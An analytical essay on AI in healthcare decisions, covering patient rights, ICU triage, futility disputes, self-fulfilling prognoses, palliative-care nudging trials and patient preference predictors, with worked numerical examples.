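Ploug and colleagues (2025) argue that risk-based regulation, including the EU's AI Act, is not enough to protect patients. The Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare* summarises their commentary, in which they identify three gaps.

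Rules based on risk don't account for individual preferences. Thomas Ploug, the lead author, says that patients have different values about accuracy, bias and the role of AI in their care. For example, one woman at a breast screening clinic may dread a missed cancer, while another dreads a needless biopsy. The clinic's software applies the same threshold to both, so a regulator who approves it in effect puts one woman's preference ahead of the other's.

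They also overlook systemic and long-term effects. An AI that reads scans might pass every safety test each year while the radiologists who rely on it lose the skill to notice its mistakes. Third, they overlook patients' loss of power. Manufacturers, hospitals and regulators can decide what level of risk is acceptable without asking the patients who bear it.

Ploug and colleagues propose that patients should have the right to:

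- request an explanation of an AI-generated diagnosis or treatment plan;
- give or withdraw consent to it;
- seek a second opinion;
- refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data about them without their consent.

These rights address the first gap best. The woman who dreads a needless biopsy can ask for a second opinion before agreeing to the procedure. The rights do less about long-term effects, since no single patient's refusal will stop radiologists from losing their skills. A right to a human second opinion would, however, force hospitals to keep some of those skills in use. None of the four rights gives patients a say in how regulators set the standards. A defender of the risk-based approach could also address the first gap without abandoning that approach, by asking manufacturers to offer several thresholds.

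### Patients who cannot use their rights

Tavory and Pelled object to the view of patients behind many such rights. Patients are often anxious, confused, impaired or dependent on a professional's judgment, they argue, but AI regulation tends to assume an autonomous person who receives notice, makes a choice and seeks a remedy if something goes wrong. Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop* outlines the argument, which they develop in a forthcoming law journal article.

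They consider notice, transparency and human involvement necessary but insufficient. A physician in the loop may be supervising the output, or may only be lending the hospital's authority to an automated process. Consent can become a way to shift responsibility to the patient. A man who signs a form about an AI treatment plan an hour before surgery has exercised a right, but he is hardly any safer, and the hospital now has a record of his consent.

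Tavory and Pelled would ask whether the software improved the patient's ability to get care, whether an accountable person remained available to help her, and whether it was clear who was responsible. These questions are closer to a frightened patient's concerns than whether she received a notice, but rules based on them are harder to enforce. An inspector can quickly check whether a hospital sent a notice, while two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a chatbot made patients more vulnerable.

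Their objection only partly applies to Article 22, because the Court reads its prohibition as applying even if the patient never invokes it. The objection still applies to the right to contest a decision, because someone has to exercise that right.

### The last intensive-care bed

In another invented case, a hospital has one free intensive-care bed at night and two patients who need it, a 62-year-old man with pneumonia and a 35-year-old woman with a rare muscle disease and a chest infection. The hospital's model ranks patients by their chance of leaving the hospital alive if they get the bed, and it puts the man first. The doctor on duty thinks the man could manage with oxygen on an ordinary ward and the woman could not, so she would give the woman the bed.

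| Patient | Survival with the bed (model) | Survival without it (doctor's estimate) | Gain from the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 62 | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Woman, 35 | 55% | 10% | 45 points |

The expected number of survivors is 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80 if the man gets the bed and 0.55 + 0.50 = 1.05 if the woman gets it. So the model can give the bed to the wrong patient even if its predictions are perfectly accurate, because it ranks people by their chance of survival rather than by how much the bed would increase that chance.

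Under the risk-based approach, the hospital would catch this when it described what the model was for. It would also grade the consequence of an error as high, check how many patients with rare diseases were in the data, and leave the decision to a person. Under the rights-based approach, the hospital would reach the same result by asking what reason it could give the woman for refusing her the bed. Because the Oviedo Convention requires equitable access to care, the hospital would also have to check whether the model had marked her down for her disability. If the model counts as an emergency triage system under the AI Act, she would have a right to an explanation. Fasan finds that the Act does not extend this right to patients diagnosed with ordinary medical devices.

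The two approaches give different answers once the model improves. Suppose its developers make it rank patients by how much they would benefit from a bed, then test it in a good trial. Of every 200 patients competing for a last bed, 118 survive when the model chooses and 110 when doctors choose. Under a risk-based view that ties authority to evidence, the hospital could now let the model allocate beds.

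On a rights-based view, those figures are not enough to decide the question. Courts owe a defendant a hearing even if a statistical model would give more accurate verdicts, and the hospital likewise owes the woman someone who can listen when she says her disease makes her readings look worse than they are. But the eight extra people who die when doctors choose also had a claim on the hospital. The argument for a human decision is stronger when a conversation might bring out facts the model lacks than when the doctor has two minutes and sees only the data the model has already used.

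Individual consent also works badly when patients compete. If the man accepts the model and the woman refuses it, the hospital cannot respect both wishes, because any ranking has to include both of them. Under Article 22, a ranking that decided the matter by itself would need explicit consent from both patients or a law authorising it. Without her consent, a legislature would have to choose for everyone, and it would probably look at the same survival figures as a risk assessor.

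The approaches can also differ over who holds the right. If the patient has a right to a human decision, a doctor who accepts the ranking without thinking violates that right. But if the clinician has a right to override the model, the woman has no complaint whether the doctor accepts the ranking or rejects it. A clinician's right can also protect a bad override. The doctor might pass over the man because he drinks, and the man might have preferred the model's decision for that reason. Under Article 22 he could consent to an automated decision, but a rule that reserves every final decision for professionals would not let him.

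A patient's right gives her little protection, however, when she is unconscious and only her doctor is there to object. Fasan mentions the legal scholar C. Casonato's proposed "right to the hero", a right to a professional with the expertise and courage to disregard an AI's output and take responsibility for doing so. Few doctors will do that if they could be fired for it. The patient's right therefore works only if clinicians are protected too, as some US lawmakers have proposed.

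### The cost of rights

Explanations, second opinions and human decisions take staff time, which burdens small hospitals most. Even voluntary standards can add to this burden. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued recommendations that leave compliance largely to individual facilities. Cohen and colleagues called for changes to ease the burden, particularly on small hospital systems, the Harvard Gazette reported.

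Suppose a hospital uses AI to read 10,000 scans a year, and a doctor needs 15 minutes to read one without it. Giving every patient a human reading would take 2,500 hours, more than one full-time doctor can work in a year. A small hospital might give up the software instead, and doctors would then miss cancers that it would have found, even though most of those patients never wanted the right to a human reading.

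Defenders of rights can reply that a right to ask for a human reading costs money only when someone uses it. If 4% of patients asked, the readings would take 100 hours. Defenders can also point out that people with money will be able to see a human doctor whatever the law says. The Council of Europe warns of "two-tier" care in which wealthier patients see doctors and less wealthy patients get chatbots. Refusing the right because of its cost would then mostly affect patients who cannot pay.

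The Council also warns of the reverse, that poorer patients may not get the latest AI. A right that is expensive to provide could make that more likely. The Council treats equitable access as subject to available resources, so by its own reasoning, cost is a legitimate reason to limit what patients can demand.

Rare and grave decisions, such as who gets the last intensive-care bed, take up little staff time in a year, so cost is a weaker objection to reserving them.

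## Machine advice on stopping life-sustaining treatment

Life-sustaining treatment is treatment without which a patient would probably die soon, such as mechanical ventilation or an implanted defibrillator, which works with no clinician present. Doctors and families who consider stopping it must ask whether the patient will die even if it continues, whether it is futile, and whether continuing it is fair to other patients. A prediction can help answer the first question and supplies facts relevant to the other two, but it cannot settle those two.

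### What a prediction can answer

Whether a patient will die is a factual question, but a useful answer has to state by when and with what treatment. The hypothetical woman with pneumonia has a 4% chance of leaving the hospital alive. That could mean that 4 in 100 patients like her survive when doctors keep treating them, or that 4 in 100 survived at hospitals where doctors stopped treating most of them. Her doctor needs to know what happens if treatment continues, which a score built from ordinary hospital records may not show.

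Futility is the judgment that a treatment cannot achieve its aim, or that what it can achieve is not worth pursuing. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a review of the ethical literature, divides definitions of futility into quantitative and qualitative ones. On a quantitative definition, a treatment is futile if its benefit is too unlikely or too small. A machine may be able to estimate the chance of benefit, but someone still has to decide what chance is too low. Thresholds such as 1% or 0.1% are arbitrary, and a patient may reasonably want a treatment that rarely works if the alternative is certain death.

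Under a qualitative definition, a treatment is futile if the quality of life it offers is too low. Prince and colleagues give the example of surgery for a blocked bowel in a permanently unconscious patient. Even if a surgeon were sure the operation would succeed, people could still disagree about whether to perform it, and better predictions would not end that disagreement.

Some hospitals avoid defining futility and let a committee decide case by case. Critics object that this only moves the decision from one set of doctors to another. The law also varies. Prince and colleagues report that Texas lets a doctor withdraw treatment she considers futile after consulting an ethics committee, while in Canada the final say rests with an independent board or the patient's substitute decision-maker. A doctor given the same 4% figure could therefore end treatment in one place but only start a negotiation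 in another.

Prince and colleagues want hospitals to treat fairness to others as a question of rationing, separate from futility. Doctors sometimes tell families that nothing more can help when the main reason for stopping is cost or scarcity. The difference matters because a family can ask for a transfer to another hospital if this one needs the bed, but a transfer is pointless if the treatment cannot work. A prediction can show how long a patient is likely to need a bed and how much she might gain from it, but people with the authority to ration have to decide what counts as a fair share. Chatbots do not seem to be a good substitute for them. They choose kidney recipients faster and more confidently than doctors but with less nuance, according to Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026).

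### The Amsterdam system

Thoral, de Metz and colleagues built a system in Amsterdam that predicts what intensive-care doctors would do, rather than predicting death. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (2026) describes how they built it.

Specialists from two Amsterdam hospitals worked with experts in choice modelling to list the criteria doctors use to decide whether to continue life support. They settled on twelve, including age, frailty, suffering, expected damage to each organ, and whether the patient would accept physical disability. Software then combined these criteria into invented patients, and the researchers removed combinations that made no medical sense.

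Of the 75 doctors invited, 36 completed the experiment: 26 specialists and 10 fellows still training in intensive care. Each doctor judged 25 invented cases, choosing between continuing treatment, continuing it for a one-week trial, and withdrawing it, for a total of 900 choices.

The researchers fitted a multinomial logit model to those choices. The model gives each patient a score for continuing, C, and a score for a time-limited trial, T. Withdrawal always scores zero. It then converts the scores into predicted shares of doctors:

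- share who would continue = e^C ÷ (e^C + e^T + 1)
- share who would try for a week = e^T ÷ (e^C + e^T + 1)
- share who would withdraw = 1 ÷ (e^C + e^T + 1)

Suppose a 70-year-old man has a frailty score of 3–4 and had a life expectancy of 6–12 months before admission. He is not improving, but his suffering is limited and he will probably need only a couple more weeks in intensive care. Doctors expect him to leave with mild heart failure (New York Heart Association class II of four), moderate lung and neurological impairment, and no other impairment. He might accept physical disability.

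The model numbers the levels of each criterion from zero and multiplies the level number by a published coefficient. Age has the levels 40, 55, 70 and 85, so 70 is level 2 and contributes 2 × −1.85 = −3.70 to C.

| Criterion | Level | Contribution to C | Contribution to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | 7.280 | 3.550 |
| Not improving | 1 | +1.250 | +0.282 |
| Age 70 | 2 | −3.700 | −1.942 |
| Frailty 3–4 | 1 | −1.080 | −0.320 |
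| Mild heart failure | 1 | −0.849 | −0.218 |
| Moderate lung impairment | 1 | −1.330 | −0.396 |
| Moderate neurological impairment | 1 | −0.700 | −0.259 |
| The other six criteria | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **0.871** | **0.697** |

The three terms are e^0.871, which is 2.39, e^0.697, which is 2.01, and 1, and they add up to 5.40. The model predicts that 44% of doctors would continue, 37% would try for a week and 19% would withdraw.

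Now suppose the patient would most likely find physical disability unacceptable, and nothing else about him changes. That subtracts 3.28 from C and 1.94 from T, which leaves −2.409 and −1.243. The three terms become 0.090, 0.289 and 1, and the predicted shares become 7%, 21% and 73%. (They add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The predicted share of doctors who would withdraw treatment has risen from 19% to 73%, although the patient's lungs, heart and chance of survival have not changed. The model was trained on doctors' choices about hypothetical patients, so it has no data on who survived. Its 73% figure is a fallible estimate of how many doctors would withdraw treatment, not of the patient's chance of survival.

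The result also depends on which doctors are polled. Thoral and colleagues published separate coefficients for specialists and fellows. For the patient who might accept disability, the specialists' coefficients give 35% for continuing, 34% for a week's trial and 31% for withdrawal. The fellows' coefficients give 52%, 46% and 2%. The fellows' figures come from only ten people and are very uncertain, but the two groups did differ overall by a statistically significant amount, mainly because the fellows gave more weight to frailty.

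Doctors also disagreed in ways that the twelve criteria do not explain. Thoral and colleagues call the model's fit good, but their published figures imply that it typically gave a probability of about 45% to the option a doctor chose, compared with 33% for guessing among three options.

A poll can still be useful because many medical societies and laws make the professional standard decisive for futility, and what colleagues would do is evidence of that standard. The model can also show doctors what influences their own choices. The specialists had expected the length of further intensive care to matter, but it had no measurable effect on their choices. Age mattered more than frailty, which surprised the researchers. If the patient in the example were 55, the share of specialists who would continue treatment would rise from 44% to 71%. The model cannot determine whether age should count for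 so much, but a team that sees this result can discuss it.

The poll leaves out much of what a doctor at the bedside knows. The invented cases had no diagnosis, and each captured a single moment, whereas doctors keep reassessing real patients as they respond to treatment. The experiment also left out religion, earlier talks with the family and the shortage of beds. All the doctors came from two hospitals in one city. The paper lists a company, Councyl, among its affiliations, so independent testing would be valuable.

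Thoral and colleagues warn that the system may reinforce majority opinion. To limit this, it shows percentages and does not recommend a choice. A doctor who wants to give her patient three more days might still find it hard to keep to that view after reading that 73% of her colleagues would withdraw treatment, even if she has noticed something the form doesn't record. The percentages reflect doctors' choices, but in similar experiments members of the public chose withdrawal more often than doctors and nurses did. Thoral and colleagues recommend testing the model with the public and with patients' groups.

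### The self-fulfilling prophecy

Software trained on what happened to real patients may learn from deaths that doctors' predictions helped to cause. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old man in a coma after his heart stopped. Tests suggest severe brain damage, his doctors and family agree to stop treatment, and he dies. The decision may have been reasonable, but his death seems to confirm the prediction of a poor outcome even though that prediction helped to bring it about.

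Stopping treatment for patients whom a model expects to die can make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose software flags 100 patients as likely to die, and 30 of them would survive if doctors kept treating them. The software is right about 70. Doctors stop treatment for 80 of the 100, chosen at random, and all 80 die. Of the 20 who stay on treatment, 6 (30%) survive. The hospital's records now show 94 deaths among the 100 flagged patients, so the software looks 94% accurate, and no one can tell from the records that 24 of the 80 would have lived.

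The error can grow if the developer retrains the software on those records. It would then give similar patients a 6% chance of survival instead of 30%. Doctors who see 6% might stop treatment for 90 of the next 100 patients, and 3 would survive. After another round of training, the software would give a 3% chance, and a hospital that requires doctors to stop treatment when the predicted chance is below 5% would stop it for all of these patients. The software's predictions of death would all be correct, even though 30 in every 100 patients could have lived with treatment.

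Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how often real deaths involve such mistakes. They studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest and were treated at one centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 1,431 died either after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome, or from organ failure or another arrest. The researchers included the latter group because doctors might have held back some treatments. They showed each case to several specialists from an international group of 38 and asked how likely the patient would have been to wake up and leave the hospital alive if life support had continued.

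At least one specialist put the chance of recovery at 1% or more in 63.8% of the cases, and all of them did in only 15.9%. The typical estimate was below 1%, and one specialist's higher estimate was enough for a case to count toward the 63.8%, so that figure does not mean that most of these patients would have recovered. The specialists also knew that the patients had died, which might have made them more pessimistic. At least one specialist's estimate was above the invented hospital's 5% threshold in 31% of cases, and all of the specialists' estimates were above it in about 5%.

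Those are opinions about what might have happened. Researchers can also follow patients whose treatment continues. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest. The study excluded anyone whose doctors withdrew life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of the 101 had a good outcome and 68 a poor one.

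The study examined four warning signs that guidelines recommend: missing eye reflexes, a severely abnormal recording of brain waves, no response in the brain's cortex to nerve stimulation, and a very high blood level of a protein released by damaged nerve cells. In the first week, a single sign could be badly wrong. Of the patients who went on to do well, 17.2% had no eye reflexes and 10.5% had the worst type of brain-wave recording. None of the 16 patients who had at least two warning signs by day 14 did well.

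This is evidence that not every poor prognosis is self-fulfilling. Goetze and colleagues add that studies in South Korea and Italy, where doctors rarely or never withdrew treatment, also found no false alarms when two signs agreed. The German study excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support early, but their warning signs were at least as bad as those of patients with poor outcomes. Most of those withdrawals were therefore probably not mistakes about recovery.

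However, 16 patients are too few to rule out a true recovery rate of up to about one in five. The test also left most patients unclassified, since fewer than a quarter of those with poor outcomes had two warning signs. The treating doctors knew the test results, which could still have affected care after the fourth week.

Timing may be the most important part of a rule. The German results were most reliable in the second week, but in the group that Elmer and colleagues studied, half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours of the arrest. A hospital that stops treatment on day three cannot justify its decision by citing the accuracy of tests on day 14.

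The two studies also define a good outcome differently. Elmer and colleagues included patients who left the hospital conscious but dependent on others, because most improve over the following months. Goetze and colleagues classed moderately severe or severe disability after a year as a poor outcome, so 25 of their 68 patients with poor outcomes were alive. Software that predicts a "poor outcome" therefore relies on a judgment about which lives are worth having, which a family may not share.

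Neither study tested an AI or included patients like the woman with pneumonia. But if software were trained on records from hospitals that withdraw treatment early, its training data would contain the same hidden mistakes.

### Predictions that start a conversation

Predicting death is the most studied use of machine learning in palliative care, according to the review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*. In several trials, researchers used these predictions to prompt doctors to talk with patients about their illness and what matters to them.

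*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of these trials, with 20,506 cancer patients at nine clinics. The clinics switched from usual care to the new system at randomly chosen times. An algorithm estimated each patient's risk of dying within six months and flagged those at 10% or more. Doctors received a weekly list of flagged patients, a weekly email comparing how often they and their colleagues had serious illness conversations, and a text message on the morning of each flagged patient's appointment, unless they opted out.

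Doctors recorded a conversation at 3.4% of appointments with flagged patients before the change and at 13.5% after it. Among patients who died, the share who received cancer drugs in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. The shares who entered a hospice, went into intensive care near the end of life or died in hospital did not change significantly.

The reduction in late treatment is less certain than the increase in conversations. It is based on 24 patients before the change and 72 after it, and the effect is much larger after statistical adjustment than in the raw figures. The trial tested the algorithm's predictions together with the emails and texts, so it cannot show how much the algorithm contributed. Doctors had more conversations even with patients the algorithm had not flagged, which suggests that some of the effect came from the emails and texts. The researchers did not measure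 whether patients felt better.

Of the 2,261 patients the algorithm flagged, 35.2% had died by the end of the trial. That rate is reasonable for deciding whom to talk to, but if the clinics had used the flag to stop treatment, they would have stopped it for 1,466 people who were still alive when the trial ended. The algorithm also did not flag 622 of the 1,417 patients who died.

Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, tested whether further prompts would help. All 4,450 patients in their trial had a predicted risk of at least 10%, and all their doctors received text reminders. The researchers randomly assigned some teams of clinicians to receive comparisons with their colleagues, and some patients to receive a short questionnaire to prepare them for the conversation. With reminders alone, 11.2% of patients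 had a recorded conversation within six months. Either addition alone raised this to 11.5%, and both together raised it to 14.1%, a barely statistically significant difference. Aggressive care at the end of life did not change significantly.

Only about half of the patients who got the questionnaire replied, but 62.1% of those 1,166 were willing to go through "everything" to possibly live longer. If a hospital had skipped the conversation and taken a high predicted risk as a sign that patients wanted less treatment, it would have been wrong about most of those who replied.

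A stronger prompt had a larger effect. In Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues' *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (2025), an algorithm identified 562 patients with advanced cancer. For some of them, the system ordered a palliative care consultation by default, and doctors had to give a reason to opt out. As a result, 44% had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care, and 6% received cancer drugs near the end of life, compared with 16%. A default order is easier to defend for a consultation, which the patient can decline, than it would be for removing a ventilator.

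In another design, a specialist checks the algorithm's selections before anyone contacts the patient's own doctor. *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care* describes a trial in which software ranks primary care patients each week and palliative care specialists review the top 40. They can exclude a patient for 90 days if a referral seems inappropriate. The reviews take up specialists' time every week.

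In a small pilot study, *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions*, hospital doctors received a model's estimates of the risk of death for 42 patients and agreed that all 42 were at risk. Their agreement does not show whether they judged the risk independently or deferred to the model.

These trials support using predictions to decide which patients to talk to and which to refer, mostly among outpatients with cancer, but none of them tested advice to withdraw life support.

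### The case for AI in futility disputes

Prince and colleagues would go further and let AI help, under regulation, in disputes about whether treatment is futile. They argue that doctors already make this judgment, often inconsistently and without explaining how they weighed the facts, so AI should be compared with current practice rather than with an ideal decision. They want doctors or courts to keep final responsibility for life-and-death decisions.

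Prince and colleagues suggest that software could set out where the family and the doctors disagree and mark any errors of fact. If a patient's daughter believes that nine days on a ventilator is normal for pneumonia, and a doctor has told her that recovery is impossible, both may be wrong, and correcting them might end the dispute. Better predictions could also make both sides more realistic. If a hospital has already agreed on a chance of survival below which doctors may refuse treatment, they think accurate predictions would make such refusals easier to justify. They also discuss software that predicts what an unconscious patient would want.

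A hospital could also survey local people about when treatment is futile and compare a family's request with the results. This would resemble the Amsterdam system, but it would poll the public. The comparison would show whether a request is unusual, but an unusual request is not necessarily unreasonable. The beliefs of a small religious group, for instance, would look unusual in almost any survey.

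For rationing, Prince and colleagues suggest ranking patients by cost and by chance of success and combining the ranks into one index. Ranks don't show how large the differences between patients are, however. Two patients with chances of 50% and 49% can be one place apart, and so can two with chances of 50% and 5%. They accept that people have to choose the principles of rationing before software can apply them.

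They take the objections seriously and, because a wrong answer can kill, would allow AI in futility decisions only if it is at least as accurate as the alternatives. Doctors are often inaccurate too, especially about patients near the end of life, so this standard may not be hard to meet. But the self-fulfilling prophecy makes it hard to check whether software meets it.

Their remedy is to give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This works in the example of 100 flagged patients because doctors chose at random whom to stop treating. Of the 20 who stayed on treatment, 14 died, which matches the true death rate of 70%. In practice, though, doctors stop treating the patients who look sickest. Suppose 50 of the 100 are very ill and 45 of them would die even with treatment, while the other 50 are less ill and 25 of them would die. Doctors stop treating all of the very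 ill patients and 30 of the others. Half of the remaining 20 die, so software that learned only from them would put the death rate at 50%, when the true figure for the whole group is 70%. Discounting the affected records can therefore make software that was too pessimistic too optimistic.

Bias is a particular danger when decisions take cost into account. Disadvantaged patients often need more expensive care because of earlier neglect, so a model may rate their treatment as poor value. Removing race or sex from the data does not solve this, because other details, such as a diagnosis, can act as proxies. Prince and colleagues reply that doctors are biased too, and that software is easier to examine for bias than a doctor's unconscious reasoning. That is plausible if outsiders can access the software and enough data to test it.

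Families in futility disputes often complain that nobody has told them the real reason for stopping, and software that cannot explain its output could make this worse. Prince and colleagues think greater accuracy can sometimes outweigh the lack of an explanation, and note that doctors cannot always explain their judgments either. Still, a family can ask a doctor what would change her mind, while an unexplained estimate of 4% gives them no reasoning to challenge.

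AI may also complicate a dispute by adding a third opinion. If its prognosis differs from the doctor's, Prince and colleagues expect the result to depend on whose view the hospital puts first. Where medical opinion has priority, a model with better proven accuracy might count most. Its prognosis could then prevail over that of the woman's own doctor, even though a doctor signs the final decision. However, Prince and colleagues say that an AI prognosis need not determine the outcome. A hospital could apply this by forbidding any score from triggering withdrawal of treatment on its own.

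They also call for testing on local patients, training, human oversight and legal protection for professionals who use these tools. A doctor who refuses to follow a tool's advice would need protection at least as much. They acknowledge that their paper is largely theoretical, and they cite no trial in which AI resolved a futility dispute.

In their view, even very accurate software might not be acceptable. If patients would rather have a relative decide for them, knowing that the relative is more likely to be wrong, respect for their autonomy may rule out leaving the decision to AI.

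## Deciding for a dying patient who cannot speak

In medical ethics, a dying patient who is competent decides about her own treatment. If she no longer can, her doctors look for an advance directive, a document in which she set out her wishes beforehand. If she left none, or it does not cover her situation, a surrogate decides. Throughout, clinicians must offer only treatment that makes medical sense. Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, said in the Harvard Gazette's *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* that doctors do what competent patients want if it is medically indicated or at least not contraindicated.

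A surrogate has less freedom than a patient. In many parts of the world the surrogate must use substituted judgment, according to *Paediatric Preference Prediction*. That means working out what the patient would have chosen and then choosing it, even if the surrogate would prefer something else. The other common standard is best interests, which means choosing whatever best promotes the patient's overall well-being. Doctors apply it themselves when an emergency leaves no time to establish her wishes, as the Technical University of Munich explains in *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*

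A rule that protects only clinicians does not protect this order. Suppose a law lets the doctor in the invented pneumonia case disregard the 4% score and ventilate her patient for three more days. If the patient had told her daughter that she never wanted a machine to keep her alive, the law helps the doctor override the patient. If the patient would have wanted every chance to survive but the doctor agrees with the score, the law does not help the patient, because no clinician objects.

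Clinicians often depart from what patients want. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a review, cites a study in which orders in the medical record matched patients' stated wishes about end-of-life care only 30.2% of the time.

### How well others know a patient's wishes

Relatives know the patient better than doctors do, but they are often wrong too. Prince and colleagues cite research in which surrogates misjudged patients' wishes in one-third to one-half of cases. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would be wrong half the time, so only the worst of these results supports their claim that surrogates are no more reliable than chance.

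One reason for the errors is that relatives' priorities can differ from the patient's. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 51.5% of family members prioritised prolonging life, compared with 37.2% of patients. Patients cared more than their families about staying independent (88.1% against 65.1%) and not being a burden (75.2% against 58.6%). Surrogates may also misunderstand the medical facts without realising it. In *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication*, 87.7% of surrogates rated their own understanding as good or excellent, while 76.4% of physicians rated surrogates' understanding as fair or worse.

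An advance directive helps less than one might expect. Most people never write one, and those that exist often fail to address the dilemma that arises, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* Even a clear directive does not settle the matter for everyone. Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues asked 5,965 people to read descriptions of seriously ill older adults and recommend what a surrogate should choose. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) gives the share of patients for whom they recommended life-sustaining treatment:

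| Patient | No directive | Directive requests treatment | Directive requests comfort care only |
|---|---|---|---|
| With dementia | 15.6% | 41.0% | 7.6% |
| Without dementia | 38.9% | 66.3% | 14.4% |

A directive requesting treatment raised the share of cases in which participants recommended treatment by more than 25 percentage points, both for patients with dementia and for those without. But participants still recommended against the patient's written request in 34% of cases without dementia and 59% of cases with it. The patients were hypothetical, and relatives making real decisions might feel more or less bound by a directive.

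Patients' wishes can also change. Prince and colleagues cite a review in which about 70% of patients' preferences for end-of-life care were stable over time, so a directive can be out of date by the time doctors need it. Brendel pointed out that some people with severe spinal cord injuries report a better quality of life a year after the injury than before it. Someone who said "I would never want to live that way" may have misjudged her ability to adapt.

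Accuracy may matter less to patients who want someone else to decide. In *Older patients and intensive care*, 73.1% of the patients interviewed would rather leave decisions about life-sustaining measures to someone else, and they named doctors and family members equally often.

### Predicting wishes from other people's answers

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor to reduce surrogates' errors. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, their idea is based on evidence that treatment preferences correlate with characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion. Researchers would survey many people about themselves and the treatment they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then compare an unconscious patient with the people surveyed and estimate the probability that she would want a particular treatment.

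Researchers in Switzerland and Germany built what they describe as the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict only whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used only demographic data, another used information that a hospital would probably have in its records, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three predicted the answer better than the participants' partners did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%.

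The software is still wrong for about 29 people in 100. Its accuracy is also hard to judge without knowing how many people said yes. If 65% of people want resuscitation, for example, software that always predicts "yes" is right 65% of the time without using any information about the individual. The comparison with partners is more informative because the partners faced the same question about the same people, but it does not show how the software would do on a harder question, such as whether to continue ventilation after nine days.

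Accuracy falls further when people change their minds. Suppose the software correctly predicts the stated wishes of 70 people in 100 on a yes-or-no question, and that 30% of those it got right and 30% of those it got wrong later change their answer. The software is now right about 58 people, made up of 49 it predicted correctly who kept their answer and 9 it predicted wrongly who switched. A relative who relies on a conversation from years ago has the same problem.

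A population model's prediction can also reflect the history of a patient's group rather than the patient's own wishes. Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this to historical mistrust and cultural differences. Software trained on such orders might predict that a Black patient wants resuscitation because other Black patients did not trust their hospitals. But leaving race out of the model might make its predictions worse for patients whose wishes do reflect their culture.

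### Predicting wishes from the patient's own words

Some critics of the original predictor objected that it ignored the patient's own reasons. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a personalized version meant to answer that objection. Rid and Wendler are among the co-authors, and Earp also co-wrote the paper by Prince and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent support for the idea. The personalized predictor would be a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, trained further on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records and interviews. Her family and doctors could then question this simulation of her.

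Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They rely partly on the Swiss test and partly on a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people about their lives for about two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's answers to a general social survey about 85% as consistently as people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later.

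This 85% is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If they do so 80% of the time, the simulations are right about 68% of the time (0.85 × 0.80). Earp and colleagues write that about 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but 68% would be barely above the top of the range for surrogates. The survey also covered general attitudes rather than medical treatment.

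Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that the study's researchers gave the model each interview transcript to read as it answered, whereas a personalized predictor would be trained on years of scattered messages. She doubts that a predictor trained this way would be as accurate.

Her main objection would apply even if it were. Suppose the woman with pneumonia once wrote to her sister, after an aunt's long death in intensive care, that nobody should ever do that to her. Her daughter and her doctor can then read the message themselves, so they don't need the predictor. The predictor may also be worse than the message, because training discards the date, the recipient and any sign that the writer was joking. If she never wrote anything relevant, the predictor answers from patterns in the general text it learned first, but still in something like her own style.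 Her daughter could not tell whether an answer was based on what her mother had written or on that general text.

Marchegiani proposes using AI to search the patient's messages and records instead. The software would show relevant statements word for word, with their date, context and source, and sort them into those for and against a treatment. The next of kin would then decide in consultation with the clinicians.

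Earp and colleagues note that a predictor could also cite evidence. In their example, the evidence is a 1990 email in which a man named John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he could not communicate. The family could check the email, but then the email would persuade them far more than the prediction would. The predictor could add more when the evidence consists of hundreds of hints, each too weak to persuade anyone alone, but its answer would also be hardest for a family to check in those cases.

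### Would a correct prediction respect the patient?

A patient can receive the care she would have chosen without having chosen it herself. Prince and colleagues accept that a population model may be accurate and still arguably fail to respect a patient's autonomy. If a daughter learns that most widows of her mother's age refuse a treatment, she has a reason to expect that her mother would refuse it too, but other widows' refusals would not be her mother's reason for refusing.

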